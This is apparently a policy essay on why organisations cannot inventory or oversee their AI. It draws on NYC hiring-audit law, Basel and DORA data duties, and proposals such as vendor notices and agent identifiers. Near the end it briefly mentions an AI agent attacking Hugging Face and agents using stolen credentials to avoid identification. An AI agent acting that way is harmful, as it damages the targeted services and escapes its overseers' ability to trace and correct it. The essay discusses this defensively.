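Lack of expertise explains some of the weak enforcement. Mayuga (2025), in *Testimony of Commissioner Vilda Vera Mayuga*, told the City Council that the department was not an expert in AI or discrimination and had received no new resources when the law passed. But the department also did not follow its own formal enforcement workbook in these reviews or consult the city's technology office, which had agreed to give technical advice.

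### Documents about a different system

A published audit can be accurate and still not describe what happens to applicants. Gerchick and colleagues found that many audits under Local Law 144 rely on measures that do not represent how employers use the audited tools.

For a tool that gives each applicant a score, the auditor calculates what share of each group scores above the median. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply, and 52 men and 48 women score in the top half. The impact ratio is 0.48 / 0.52, or about 0.92, which looks reassuring. But the employer interviews only the top 20, and 14 of those are men. Measured at the point where the employer makes its decision, the ratio is much worse:

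0.06 / 0.14 ≈ 0.43

Both figures are correct, but the employer has to publish only the 0.92.

An employer using a tool for the first time can also rely on an audit based on other employers' applicants, even if they applied for a different kind of job. A hospital could start ranking nurses with a tool that was audited using data on software engineers. If there is too little real data, the auditor may use test data, and the department requires only an explanation of where that data came from. The guidance requires a new audit every year but does not mention updates to the tool, so a vendor could replace the model a month after the audit.

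Other kinds of records go wrong in the same way. Homeland Security's inventory listed ICE's translation tool as "pre-deployment" for about a year after officers had started using it. An official who read the entry would have thought the tool was still only planned and didn't need monitoring yet.

### Duties that favour those who do not look

A knowledge-triggered duty, such as the duty to report an AI incident by a deadline, begins only when an organisation becomes aware of a fact. Suppose two banks use the same faulty system and each has ten serious incidents in a year. One tests its decisions every month and finds eight, while the other waits for complaints and finds one. The careful bank must report and investigate eight incidents and risks lawsuits, and it would look eight times as dangerous to anyone comparing the two records.

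Anthropic was in the same position as the careful bank in July 2026, when it reviewed old test records and found three incidents it had not known about. A developer that had never reviewed its records would not have known about such incidents and so could not have disclosed them.

Local Law 144 requires employers to audit regardless of what they already know. Employers still have an incentive not to know, because an audit produces evidence that others can use in court. Wright and colleagues put the maximum fine at $547,500 a year, or $1,500 a day for one continuing violation, and note that a discrimination case can cost much more. An employer's lawyer might reasonably advise that having no audit is safer than publishing an unfavourable one.

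The published results are consistent with employers withholding unfavourable audits. Of the 386 impact ratios that Wright and colleagues collected, only nine were below 0.8. Yet auditors interviewed for a companion study said that many tools, perhaps most, fall below that level. Several had clients who paid for an audit of a covered tool and then did not publish it. Auditors have a commercial reason to describe bias as common, and the published tools may be better than average. But one employer took down an audit that showed ratios below 0.8 in two categories. It did not answer the researchers, and it may have removed the audit because it had stopped using the tool in New York.

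The enforcing department was in much the same position as the bank that waits for complaints. It told the comptroller it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance. Timko and Schmidt report that it accepted ten of the comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part, but declined to research why complaints were so rare or to set up a process for finding violations without them. The department may be right about compliance, but it had gathered hardly any evidence that could have proved it wrong.

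### Knowing about a problem without being able to fix it

The AI Act partly addresses this failure. Article 26 requires deployers of high-risk systems to assign human oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. An organisation can quickly write these requirements into a job description, but it is harder to establish whether the person can really stop a profitable system.

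In their July 2026 test of NIST's AI RMF at a simulated lender, Simons and Broniatowski tried to find where the framework breaks down. The language model GPT-5.5 played four roles, each of which faced three problems: a loan refusal with a weak justification, an apparent disparity affecting a protected group, and staff who had come to rely too heavily on the AI. The test covered two AI systems, a loan-scoring model and an assistant for loan officers. GPT-5.5 answered five times for each combination of role, problem and system.

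The grader scored each answer separately, from 0 to 2 on each criterion, and gave all 120 answers full marks for identifying who was responsible for what. Scores differed on whether a warning would reach somebody who could act on it and staff would get back a decision they could carry out.

| Simulated role | Answers with a strong link to authority | Answers judged to produce real governance value |
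|---|---|---|
| Senior executive | 30 of 30 | 30 of 30 |
| Line executive | 19 of 30 | 18 of 30 |
| Middle manager | 6 of 30 | 6 of 30 |
| System owner | 3 of 30 | 3 of 30 |

The system owner is closest to the AI and would probably notice a fault first, but almost never had a way to reach someone who could correct it. Only 22 of the 120 answers plausibly reduced risk, 17 about the scoring model and 5 about the assistant. Over-reliance on the assistant was the hardest combination. None of those 20 answers was judged likely to reduce the risk, although in most of them the framework fitted the system well enough to make the problem visible.

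No real lender took part, and the design accounts for some of the result, because a model that plays a junior employee and describes that employee's limited powers will score poorly on access to authority. Still, Simons and Broniatowski point out that their simulated staff knew unusually well who could decide what. Real employees often don't know this, so their warnings may stall even earlier.

Time is a separate constraint, and senior officials can lack it too. In October 2026, Rudolf Rojas, an IT programme manager and security lead at the US Agriculture Department, said that keeping a human in the loop had become "untenable" because the department no longer had the staff or contractors for it. Will (2026), in *Keeping a human in the AI loop is ‘untenable’ due to cuts*, reports that Rojas wanted AI agents to do the work and report back, but only with minimal privileges for the agents, a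 good risk management framework, a prior analysis of the networks and continuous monitoring.

A rough calculation supports Rojas's claim about the shortage. If agents take 2,000 actions a day and a person needs one minute to check each, the checking takes about 33 hours a day, which is the work of more than four full-time employees. But the conditions Rojas set also require skilled staff to restrict the agents' permissions, watch the monitoring and respond to alerts. A department that has lost its reviewers may not have enough people for this alternative either.

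Rojas made the remarks at a conference and did not announce a policy. At the same event, an adviser at Customs and Border Protection argued for keeping humans involved. Rojas's remarks conflict with M-25-21 if they extend to high-impact uses, because the memorandum requires suitable human oversight for those uses. A department in that position could comply on paper by naming a reviewer for each system, even if that reviewer approved hundreds of actions an hour without reading them.

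### Decoupling and premature load-bearing

*Institutionalized Organizations* (1977), by the sociologists John Meyer and Brian Rowan, is the classic account of organisations whose policies and practice diverge. They argue that organisations adopt many of their formal structures because society expects them, and that these structures bring legitimacy and resources whether or not they help with the work. The expected structures often fit the work badly or conflict with one another. An organisation can cope by decoupling, which means keeping the formal structure while its staff work in whatever way is practical. This can happen without anyone intending to deceive. The organisation then tends to avoid close inspection, which would expose the difference, and managers and outsiders trust that people are doing their jobs properly.

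Lant Pritchett, Michael Woolcock and Matt Andrews describe a different mechanism in *Looking Like a State* (2013), a study of why governments in developing countries fail to carry out their own policies. Reformers expect a weak organisation to improve quickly, so they give it tasks that would strain a much stronger one. Pritchett and his colleagues call this premature load-bearing, like putting weight on a structure before it can hold it. The organisation fails at the new task, and the stress can also damage the capability it already had. The paper adds that such organisations often survive by copying the outward appearance of successful ones, which is close to what Meyer and Rowan describe.

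More money and staff should help an organisation that lacks the capacity to follow its policy, but one that has decoupled the policy from its work may use them to produce more policy.

The companies in EY's survey look like cases of decoupling, since 98% had a formal AI policy but about a quarter admitted they could not detect unauthorised agents. An employer that publishes a median-based audit but interviews only the top 20 applicants is another example, because the audit satisfies outsiders while hiring continues as before. Simons and Broniatowski similarly warn that organisations can adopt the visible parts of the AI RMF, such as meetings and dashboards, and avoid the burdensome ones, such as restricting how staff use a system.

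The Agriculture Department is a closer example of premature load-bearing, although the cuts there weakened the organisation and did not add to its duties. The IRS team that suspended its quality reviews after losing most of its staff is a similar case. Neither case proves the stronger part of the theory, that excessive duties weaken an organisation, because budget decisions weakened both.

Some of the failures fit neither theory. IRS officials failed because they did not know that ID.me used AI, not because they had separated policy from practice or been worn down by a new burden. An employer that pays for an audit and hides the result has both the capacity and the knowledge, and self-interest explains its behaviour well enough.

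The city department that enforces Local Law 144 received a difficult law without the expertise or money to enforce it, which is premature load-bearing. It also left its own enforcement workbook unused, which looks like decoupling. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026) reports that the department now has a new commissioner, more funding and staff, and a research and analytics division, and that algorithmic decision-making is among its priorities. These changes may soon help distinguish the two explanations. If the department starts finding employers that use covered tools and have published nothing, a lack of capacity was probably the main obstacle. But if it still reviews only the audits that employers choose to post, something other than its budget is limiting enforcement.

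## Whether rules bring about the capacities they presuppose

A rule that depends on a missing capacity may still work if organisations build the capacity to comply. AI rules are too recent to show how often this happens. US federal AI inventories, for example, have grown under a duty to report, but much of that growth is new AI. Older rules are a better test because several required organisations to list or trace things they had previously listed or traced badly or not at all.

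### Two views of what a duty does

*Management-Based Regulation* (Coglianese and Lazer, 2003) gives the classic account of how a duty can build capacity. Telling firms which equipment to use and limiting the harm they may cause both work poorly when firms differ a great deal and the harm is hard to measure. A regulator can instead require each firm to study its own risks, plan how to control them and keep records. US food safety rules, for example, require meat processors to identify the points in production where contamination can occur and to monitor each one. An inspector doesn't know where those points are in every plant, but the processor can find out, and the duty gives it a reason to.

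The argument applies well to AI inventories. No inspector can know that a recruiter has switched on a ranking function, and few companies would search for such functions unprompted, because searching costs money now and may turn up systems that bring more duties and legal risk. On this view, poor results after ten years of supervision would be a serious objection to the rule, but poor results in the first year are not, since the rule works by exposing the missing capacity. Coglianese and Lazer also recognise that firms can write plans and ignore them, so a regulator has to be able to tell a serious plan from an empty one.

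Frimpong argues that regulation can leave an organisation with less control over its AI than it had before. Frimpong calls this hypothesis "governance inversion" and proposes four mechanisms. Under new rules, a bank spreads responsibility for its lending AI across technology, compliance, legal and data teams, so nobody has clear authority to decide. It sets up committees that outsiders can see but that can't stop a system. It relies more on vendors, who hold the technical control. Every change now needs several reviews, so the bank reacts slowly when the AI goes wrong. Frimpong says this goes further than decoupling because the new structures themselves weaken control.

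Frimpong offers six propositions for other researchers to examine and suggests an index to measure the gap between formal governance and real control, but does not test the hypothesis. One proposition is close to circular because it predicts inversion in organisations that have many formal structures but no matching concentration of authority, and the paper's indicator of inversion includes those same two features.

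A rule can reduce a company's capacity to oversee AI by taking up staff time. If four people look after a company's AI and a new rule requires each of them to spend two days a week on paperwork, they have 40% less time to check systems. Whether that is worthwhile depends on whether the company learns anything new from the paperwork.

### Thirteen years of the Basel data principles

The financial crisis that began in 2007 showed that large banks' data systems were inadequate for managing their risks. In January 2013 the Basel Committee, which sets international standards for bank supervision, published principles known as BCBS 239. Under the eleven principles that apply to banks, a bank should be able to combine risk data from all its parts accurately, completely and quickly, even in a crisis. It can hardly do this without data lineage. The largest banks had three years to comply.

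The Basel Committee's *Progress in adopting the Principles for effective risk data aggregation* (2023) reports how supervisors graded 31 of the world's most important banks in June 2022, more than six years after the deadline for compliance. Two banks complied fully with every principle, and there was no principle that all 31 fully met. None of the banks in the previous report, from 2020, had complied fully.

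The count of two compliant banks out of 31 understates how well the others did, because it includes only banks that fully complied with every principle. A bank with ten 4s and one 3 is counted among the 29 that fell short. Supervisors grade compliance with each principle from 1 (not adopted) to 4 (fully complied with), and a 3 means that only minor work remains. Most banks had a 3 or 4 across the principles.

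The trend is harder to defend, because nearly all of the improvement in grades between 2017 and 2022 came by 2019. Kutler (2026), in *After 13 Years, Compliance with the BCBS Risk Data Principles Is Incomplete*, reports that the average rose by only 0.03 between 2019 and 2022. At that rate, gaining one full grade would take a century. On governance, more banks reached the top grade, but the average fell slightly because others slipped and one dropped to the lowest grade. Some of this may be because supervisors in some countries had begun to inspect banks more closely and the pandemic had exposed existing faults.

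The Committee's findings suggest that the principles failed at least partly because banks did too little to meet them, rather than because the principles demanded too much. Banks' programmes were often underfunded and too narrow, and boards paid them too little attention. Supervisors mostly responded with follow-up letters or orders for an independent review. They very rarely restricted a bank's business or made it hold more capital, even where progress was poor, and some countries never made the principles binding. BCBS 239 is therefore mainly evidence about a weakly enforced duty. Enforcement may be getting stronger, as Kutler reports that the European Central Bank has made the subject a priority and threatens to escalate against banks that don't improve.

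There is also some support for the paperwork view. Some banks considered themselves fully compliant, in some cases since several reviews ago, while they were still running multi-year programmes to fix widespread faults in their data. Most of them could claim this because they had read the principles narrowly. But the Committee also found real improvements. Some banks had cut the number of separate IT systems and moved data into central stores, which a bank wouldn't do just to complete paperwork. The review contains no evidence that the principles reduced anyone's control.

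The evidence of improvement is weakest for data lineage. In January 2026 the Basel Committee still called it challenging, citing old systems, scattered data, data paths that keep changing, and difficulty finding suitable software. It suggested that banks could win funding for automated tools by showing that lineage cuts costs. Thirteen years after the duty was introduced, it had apparently not been enough on its own to secure that funding.

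### The DORA registers

The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has applied to banks, insurers and other financial firms since January 2025. It requires each firm to keep a register of all its contracts with outside suppliers of IT services. Supervisors use the registers to find suppliers whose failure would disrupt many firms at once.

The EU's three financial supervisory authorities (the ESAs) ran a voluntary trial in 2024. Firms took part on a "best effort" basis and could leave entries incomplete. Of the 947 registers the ESAs analysed, 6.5% passed all 116 data quality checks, and half of the others failed fewer than five (ESAs, 2024). In total, a little over half of the registers failed fewer than five checks or none.

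A long list of checks makes a low pass rate almost inevitable. Suppose a register has a 97.7% chance of passing each check, independently of the others. Its chance of passing all of them is:

0.977¹¹⁶ ≈ 0.067

That is almost exactly the share that passed. But if every register had been that good, about 86% of those that failed would have failed fewer than five checks. Only 50% did, so a large minority of firms had much bigger problems.

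Filing became compulsory in 2025, and the first results were poor. In France, 84% of firms filed, but the EU system could process only 39% of the registers they sent, according to ACPR's *Résilience opérationnelle numérique* (2025), a presentation by the French banking and insurance supervisor. About a third of all the firms that should have filed therefore produced a usable register:

0.84 × 0.39 ≈ 0.33

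The second round went far better, at least in the Netherlands. *DORA-update 7* (2026), from the Dutch financial markets authority (AFM), reports that the European Banking Authority (EBA) accepted 40% of AFM-supervised firms' registers in 2025 and 94% in 2026. The rate rose even though the task had become harder. The AFM had converted firms' Excel files into the required technical format in 2025, but firms had to do it themselves in 2026.

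The AFM attributes part of the rise to experience. It also automated the exchange with the EBA, so firms received feedback on their errors and could refile as often as they needed to. An example in the EBA's *Explanation of data quality feedback from Register* (2025) gives the table, row and column of an error and the reason for it, such as a company identifier that does not exist in the international database. A clerk can correct an error like this without understanding the whole regulation.

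It is unclear how much of the improvement came from firms knowing more about their suppliers, because some of the early failures had little to do with knowledge. The ACPR admits that authorities changed the validation rules during the filing period. AFME's *DORA Register of Information* (2025), a position paper from an association of financial firms, adds that some common errors came from details such as capital letters. AFME also objects that firms had to supply identifiers that their suppliers were not obliged to have. AFME wants a lighter burden, but its examples are believable.

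Firms can also comply with a rule on paper without having the capacity it presupposes. A register can pass the technical checks with meaningless entries, so the EBA added a review of the content in 2026. The Central Bank of Ireland's *Reporting Registers of Information* gives two examples of what the review would flag: a dummy code in place of a supplier's parent company and a supplier named "not applicable". Supervisors presumably chose these examples because firms had tried them. Pressure to pass validation may encourage such entries. BVI's *Information Einreichungsperiode Informationsregister 2026*, guidance from the German fund industry, explains that a register counts as properly filed only once it passes the EU's validation rules. Luxembourg's supervisor noted that the EU's checks would cover many more fields in 2026 and warned that registers accepted in 2025 might now be rejected,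 according to Vixio's *Regulatory Reporting*.

Neither kind of check will reveal a supplier that a firm has left out of its register. The rise from 40% to 94% is therefore good evidence that firms learned to produce a valid register, but weaker evidence that they know all their suppliers. The 6.5% from the trial isn't comparable with those figures, because it is the share of flawless registers among those submitted by volunteers across the EU.

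Even so, the ESAs used the flawed registers of 2025 to designate 19 critical suppliers for direct EU oversight, according to their *Joint Committee Annual Report 2025* (2026). A register with gaps can still show which suppliers serve hundreds of firms.

Many Dutch firms also hired outside companies to convert their registers, and some hired them to help complete the registers. Under Frimpong's hypothesis, this would count as control moving to vendors. Paying someone to convert a file is harmless, but a firm that pays someone else to work out who its suppliers are gets a document and may learn little from it. The AFM doesn't say how common each kind of help was.

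Incident reporting under DORA initially worked less well than the registers eventually did. The AFM received 65 reports of major incidents in 2025, fewer than it expected, although its inspections found that most firms could detect disruptions in good time. French evidence suggests that firms have trouble between detecting an incident and reporting it. The ACPR found that firms rarely met the requirement to report within four hours of classifying an incident as major and within 24 hours of detecting it. In about 60% of cases, the incident was already over when the first report arrived. Some firms misunderstood the criteria for a major incident, and some wrongly downgraded incidents because they had already repaired the damage.

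These figures cover only the first year, so incident reporting may improve as the registers did. But a supervisor can see when a firm has not filed its annual register and send a reminder, which it can't do for an incident it doesn't know about.

### Model inventories at US banks

US banks were listing their models long before chatbots became widespread. In 2011 the Federal Reserve and another federal bank regulator told banks to keep an inventory of models in use, in development or recently retired, and to have models checked by people who had not built them. Regulators have since replaced this guidance, known as SR 11-7.

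The model inventory that banks kept under SR 11-7 is the closest precedent for an AI inventory, and it included a good deal of older AI. SR 11-7 defined a model as a quantitative method that turns input data into quantitative estimates. A system that scores loan applicants clearly meets this definition, but a chatbot that drafts letters to them fits it badly because its output is text. Banks also had to decide whether a complicated spreadsheet was a model, and whether to list one model used for three products as one entry or three. The IRS and GAO later had a similar argument over AI uses.

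Large banks now have whole departments for model risk, which suggests that guidance backed by regular examinations can build a lasting capacity. It's hard to say more, because examiners keep their findings about individual banks confidential, and outsiders can't count how many models are missing from banks' inventories. Banks also had their own reason to keep track of their models, since a faulty pricing model loses them money. An employer may never notice the loss when its recruitment software turns away good applicants.

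### An order to search

In October 2022, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) issued Binding Operational Directive 23-01, which orders federal civilian agencies to search automatically for the devices on their networks. By April 2023, each agency had to run a discovery scan every seven days, covering at least all the older-style (IPv4) internet addresses it uses. It also had to start checking the devices it found for known weaknesses every 14 days and send the results automatically to a central dashboard. A CISA programme already supplied agencies with tools for this.

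A scan lists any server that responds to it, even one that an official has forgotten or would rather not mention. The directive also settles most disputes about what to count, because its unit is a device with a network address. A scan can still miss devices, since it covers only the addresses that the agency knows it has.

Unfortunately, the directive excludes software services operated by outside companies, where much embedded AI runs. It also excludes short-lived components such as containers (packages in which programs run, sometimes for only a few minutes). If somebody used an unapproved chatbot on a laptop, the results would list the laptop but not show the chatbot.

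### Why the results differ

| | Basel principles | DORA registers | SR 11-7 inventories | BOD 23-01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervision | Bank supervisors; grades published only in aggregate | National supervisors and the EBA; every register checked | Bank examiners; findings confidential | CISA, through a central dashboard |
| Penalties | Available in many countries, severe ones rarely used | Available; in France 2025 was mainly a year of support | None for departing from guidance as such, but examiners can act on unsafe practice | No fines |
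| Unit counted | None; the duty concerns the quality of data and reports | A contract for IT services | A model, with disputed edges | A device with a network address |
| Automation | Partial; much manual work remains | Automatic checks of what firms enter | Mostly human judgement | Automatic search |
| Time allowed | Three years | Two years, then yearly filing | No fixed deadline | Six months |
| Known result | 2 of 31 banks fully compliant after nine years | 40% accepted, then 94% a year later (AFM firms) | No public count | Weekly search required; completeness uncertain |

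Time alone explains little, since the Basel principles have been in place the longest and banks have still not fully implemented them. Fear of penalties doesn't seem to explain the Dutch improvement, because the AFM attributes it to experience and outside help. The clearest difference between DORA and Basel is that a firm filing a DORA register could quickly find out in detail what was wrong with it, while a bank under BCBS 239 might wait years between reviews to be told that its data architecture needed "significant actions".

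But writing down contracts is also much easier than tracing data through systems a bank has accumulated over decades, so better feedback alone might not have made the Basel principles work. With only four cases, and most of the explanations varying together, nobody can say how much each explanation contributed.

DORA could allow a cleaner test. It exempts insurance intermediaries that have fewer than 250 employees and fall below certain financial limits. Researchers could ask firms just above and just below the threshold to produce a full list of their suppliers within a day. If the regulated firms did better, the duty probably built some capacity. If they had more policies and committees but did no better, or took longer to switch a supplier off, that would be the first real evidence for governance inversion.

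### What carries over to AI

The DORA experience is encouraging for AI that an organisation buys under a contract. A yearly register with fixed fields, quick feedback and the right to file again could probably produce valid entries for most known systems within two or three rounds. Financial firms could start with their existing registers and ask each supplier which of its services contain AI. The first year would go badly, but that wouldn't prove that the duty was a mistake.

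The comparison is much less favourable for unsanctioned tools and embedded AI. An AI function inside familiar software has no signed contract or network address of its own that would help an organisation find it. Software can check the entries in an AI inventory as easily as those in a DORA register, but no scan yet finds AI uses as reliably as a network scan finds servers. A rule that copied only the DORA part would produce well-formed lists, but they would cover only the AI that purchasing departments already knew about.

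Model provenance is somewhere in between. A supplier can enter a model's name and version in a field, like a company identifier, and an automatic check could reject a version that doesn't exist. But AFME's complaint would apply here too, because a deployer can't fill in the field if its vendor has no duty to supply the information.

The ability to trace data is the capacity that a legal duty is least likely to produce on schedule. The banks in the Basel review have struggled with it, although they are among the richest organisations in the world and their supervisors have watched them closely for years. The AI Act's rules for high-risk uses start to apply in December 2027, but they will probably not get other companies to trace everything their AI can reach by then. Article 10 of the Act, which covers training data, is more achievable than the banks' experience suggests, because much of their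 trouble came from old systems and developers of new systems can record where their data came from as they collect it. But a deployer that connects an assistant to twenty years of shared folders has the same problem as the banks.

AI may itself make tracing easier by reading old code and documenting how data flows through it. The Basel Committee wrote in January 2026 that banks had only begun to use it for this, and warned that the results depend on the quality of the input data.

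The biggest difference may be that every case here had a supervisor that already knew which organisations it was responsible for and had regular contact with them. A retailer that ranks job applicants with AI has no annual examination and no register to file, and the authority responsible for it may not know that it uses AI. For that retailer, New York City's Local Law 144 is a closer precedent than DORA. The department enforcing the law reviewed only employers that had already published an audit.

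## How rules can be written for organisations that lack these capacities

Many organisations cannot list their AI systems. Legislators can require the list before anything else, wait until compliance is easier, place the duty on a vendor that already has the information, or pay outsiders to find what the organisation misses. Governments have tried most of these approaches, but usually outside AI, and researchers have measured the effects of very few.

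| Design | Where it exists | Evidence so far | Who bears most of the cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| List first, other duties later | US federal agencies; DORA registers | Valid entries rise quickly with feedback; completeness unmeasured | Organisations, especially small ones |
| Postpone duties | EU high-risk rules | None yet | People the systems affect |
| Duties on vendors | Parts of the AI Act; US federal purchasing | None yet | Vendors |
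| Defaults for missing facts | EU compute guidelines; EU product liability | None yet for AI | Whoever cannot supply the fact |
| Block until registered | Illinois, for frontier developers; some companies' IT rules | Small technical tests of restricted agents | Staff who wait for approval |
| Agent identifiers and logs | Voluntary products and standards | None on catching incidents | Agent developers and operators |
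| Leniency for self-reported gaps | US environmental law | Companies disclosed mostly minor violations | The public, if leniency is too generous |
| Duties based on what an organisation should have known | Partly in US state AI laws and medical device rules | None for AI | Organisations with little data or staff |
| Discovery by outsiders | Public auditors, researchers, whistleblowers | Finds missing systems, but cannot count those that remain | Mostly taxpayers |

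### Requiring the list first

The most direct approach is to require organisations to build the missing capacity first. For example, a rule could give them a year to find their AI systems, during which the regulator returns errors for correction without issuing fines. Further duties would begin later. M-25-21 roughly follows this order, with an inventory in 2025 and minimum practices from April 2026. DORA began with a voluntary trial.

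For AI, the first round should cover how firms searched as well as what they found. A firm could report which software products it checked, how and when. An inspector could then pick ten products at random from those the firm had marked as free of AI and examine them closely, to find embedded AI that a check of the entries alone can't reveal. If 20 of 200 such products contained AI, the ten checks would find at least one of them about two times in three.

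Checking products would take small firms more time relative to their size. If each check takes two hours, a firm with 15 employees and 30 products needs 60 hours, or four hours per employee. A company with 5,000 employees and 400 products needs 800 hours, or about ten minutes per employee.

The European Union's 2026 amendments let all small and medium-sized providers of high-risk systems use a simplified quality management system, which had been available only to the very smallest. A small deployer would gain more from having to list only the AI uses that affect people's jobs, money or health. Exempting whole products is riskier. According to GAO, US agencies may leave some common commercial products out of their public inventories, but embedded AI tends to arrive in those products.

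A detailed list would also help attackers. If somebody finds a way to make a certain model leak data, they could use a register to find every company that runs it. A regulator could publish each system's purpose and owner and keep model versions and permissions confidential, but a central store of confidential lists would also attract attackers. Companies could instead keep the detailed lists themselves and send the regulator only a dated hash of each one. After an incident, an inspector could use the hash to check whether anybody had rewritten the list. This would take little work, though it seems to be untried for AI inventories.

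### The EU's decision to wait

The European Union delayed the high-risk duties for Annex III uses by 16 months, to December 2027, and those for Annex I products by a year, to August 2028. Its reasons are somewhat persuasive. Providers need technical standards to know how to show that a system is accurate and robust, and some need an approved outside body to assess their systems. The legislators wrote that the late standards and assessment arrangements had already made compliance more burdensome than expected, and that keeping the original date risked raising costs significantly. *Next stop on the Digital Omnibus*, an alert from the law firm Paul, Weiss, adds that the Commission's guidelines on which systems count as high-risk were still a draft when the final text emerged.

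The Commission had originally proposed that the duties begin some months after it confirmed that standards and other support were ready, with the same two dates as the latest possible start. Legislators chose fixed dates, which companies can plan for. But the standards may not be ready by December 2027, and the same argument for delay could then be made again.

The main objection to the delay is that people go without protection in the meantime. If a ranking tool marks down an older applicant in early 2027, the applicant can still sue for age discrimination. But the employer has no duty yet under Article 26 to monitor the tool or keep its logs, so the applicant may have little evidence. In a joint opinion in January 2026, the EU's data protection authorities urged legislators to keep the delay as short as possible.

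The delay also permanently enlarges the group of exempt systems, because vendors have longer to bring products to market under the European Union's exemption for older systems. The exemption also covers units sold later, so a recruitment product first sold in November 2027 could reach new private customers in 2030 without meeting the high-risk requirements, if its design stays much the same.

Postponing the high-risk duties also does little for deployers, because it doesn't require them to start identifying the AI systems they use. The law firm VdA reports that the deadline for countries to set up regulatory sandboxes, in which companies test AI under supervision, has moved too, to 2 August 2027. Some sandboxes could therefore open as late as four months before the first high-risk duties apply.

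A deployer can list its AI uses without any technical standard. The EU could therefore have postponed the testing and documentation duties but still asked deployers for a simple list of their Annex III uses from August 2026. Deployers would have kept most of the relief from the postponement and used the extra time to identify those uses.

Two other changes in the same law affect capacity more directly. One replaces a binding template for providers' monitoring plans with guidance and a voluntary template. This gives providers flexibility, but free-form plans are harder to check automatically, and quick automatic feedback seems to have helped firms with their DORA registers.

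The second change makes some harm easier to detect. The new Article 4a allows deployers, in exceptional cases, to process sensitive data such as ethnic origin to check for bias, though it does not require anyone to check. Previously the Act gave this permission only to providers of high-risk systems. The bank that could not compare its loan decisions by ethnic origin may now have a legal basis for doing so, if no other data would work and it deletes the data afterwards.

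### Moving duties to vendors

A vendor knows when it adds an AI function and can find out which model the function uses. Suppose it has 2,000 customers, and each would need three hours to discover the function. If the vendor spent ten hours preparing a notice and each customer spent ten minutes reading it, the total work would fall from 6,000 hours to about 343.

The AI Act already applies this idea to dealings between the companies that build a high-risk system, and US federal purchasing rules apply it to some contracts. A broader rule could require every vendor of business software to announce new AI functions, name the model and version, and leave each function off until an administrator switches it on. The last requirement would probably help most, because it works even if nobody reads the announcement.

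However, vendors cannot supply all the information an organisation needs. The company behind a general chatbot doesn't know that a personnel office uses it to rank applicants. If an employee signs up for a free tool, the notice goes to the employee, who already knows, and not to the employer. Vendors that fear penalties may also declare that every product "may contain AI", which would give customers no useful information. The cost would be hardest to bear for small vendors, which often depend on larger suppliers for the same facts.

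### Deciding what a missing fact means

A rule can set a default that applies when nobody supplies a fact. For example, the Commission substitutes a fixed figure when the training compute of a modified model is unknown. A default pressures the party it disadvantages to supply the fact, so it should fall on the party that has it. The Commission's default is partly misplaced, because it falls on the company that modifies the model, while the original developer knows how much compute was used.

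The EU's revised Product Liability Directive covers software, including AI, and applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. If a manufacturer fails to disclose relevant evidence when a court orders it to, the court presumes that the product was defective. But the order covers only evidence the manufacturer has, so a company that never kept logs may escape this presumption. The directive also would not help a rejected job applicant, because it compensates only for injury, damaged property and lost data.

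Rules can also make clear what it means when an organisation discloses nothing. Under New York City's Local Law 144, an employer that publishes nothing may be breaking the law or may have no tool that the law covers. Under the EU's AI Act, by contrast, a provider that decides its system poses no significant risk, even though its use appears in Annex III, must document that decision and register the system. The European Union shortened the registration form in 2026 but kept the duty to register.

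New York City could ask employers for a one-line statement each year that they use no covered tool. An inspector could then check a sample. An employer that misunderstands its own software might still sign a false statement, but the city would at least know whom to ask.

### Blocking tools until someone registers them

A company can set its network and accounts to block AI tools that are not on its list of registered tools. An employee who wants a new one fills in a form that states the purpose and the data involved and names an owner. The list stays more complete because registration is the only official way to get access.

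From 1 January 2027, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* will bar large frontier developers from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in the state unless they have a current disclosure statement and have paid a fee. They must renew the statement every year, and sooner if important facts change. This is feasible because very few companies train such models, and a state could not easily do the same for every employer that uses a chatbot.

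Inside a company, the main drawback of blocking AI tools until they are approved is delay. If approval takes three weeks, some staff will use AI on their own phones, and the company will know less about that use than before. Automatically approving harmless uses would reduce that temptation. Blocking also fails against embedded AI, because it shares an address with software that staff need.

Blocking unsanctioned AI tools intrudes less on staff than searching for them. A network can refuse a connection without recording who tried it, whereas browser histories and device scans show what individual employees do on their computers all day. An employer could use those records to discipline people or rate their work. Any law that requires a search for unsanctioned AI should therefore limit who can see the results and forbid their use for other purposes.

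### Identifiers and activity logs for agents

Agents are especially hard to list because staff can create them in minutes. *Visibility into AI Agents* (2024), by Alan Chan and colleagues, proposed three remedies: identifiers that show when an agent is acting and who is behind it, real-time monitoring, and logs of what agents do.

A typical identifier relies on cryptography. An operator registers an agent and receives a private key, which the agent uses to sign each request it sends. The website checks the signature against a public directory to find out which operator to contact if something goes wrong. Within a company, the identifier could also expire unless a named owner renews it. In the earlier example, the forgotten agent that reconciled invoices would have lost its access a few months after its owner changed jobs.

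Some companies have begun to give AI agents identifiers, but this remains voluntary. In 2025 OpenAI's ChatGPT agent began signing its web requests, and Microsoft introduced a directory that gives agents their own identities. NIST started work on standards for agent identity in early 2026. Neither the AI Act nor the frontier-model laws of California, New York and Illinois require agents to carry an identifier, and there is no reliable count of how many agents have one.

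The Hugging Face break-in shows the limits of identifiers. Hugging Face could tell that an AI agent had attacked it, but not whose agent it was. An agent that uses stolen credentials is unlikely to present its own identifier, so a voluntary identifier scheme mainly identifies agents that are behaving normally.

Searchable logs would have helped more. If OpenAI could have searched logs for agents that had contacted Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July, it might have identified them on the day Hugging Face announced the attack. But such logs hold private data, cost money to store, and can go unread, as Anthropic's test records did for about three months.

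### Rewarding organisations that look

An organisation that searches thoroughly finds more problems to report, so a rule can end up punishing diligence. One remedy is leniency towards organisations that report their own violations. The US Environmental Protection Agency waives the punitive part of a fine for companies that discover a violation through their own audits, report it within 21 days and correct it promptly. The agency can still recover whatever the company gained by breaking the rule.

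This is one of the few designs that has been properly evaluated. Alexander Pfaff and Chris Sanchirico's *Big Field, Small Potatoes* (2004) found that the violations companies disclosed were mostly minor compared with those the agency found itself. An AI version might similarly produce many reports of blank inventory fields and few of discriminatory systems. It should at least require organisations to make a genuine search for violations and fix what they find, and leave victims free to sue.

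Illinois offers another kind of protection by exempting incident reports from its freedom-of-information law. Developers may report more readily if journalists cannot obtain the reports, but outsiders lose a way to check whether the state acted on them. The state's first anonymised summary is due by January 2029.

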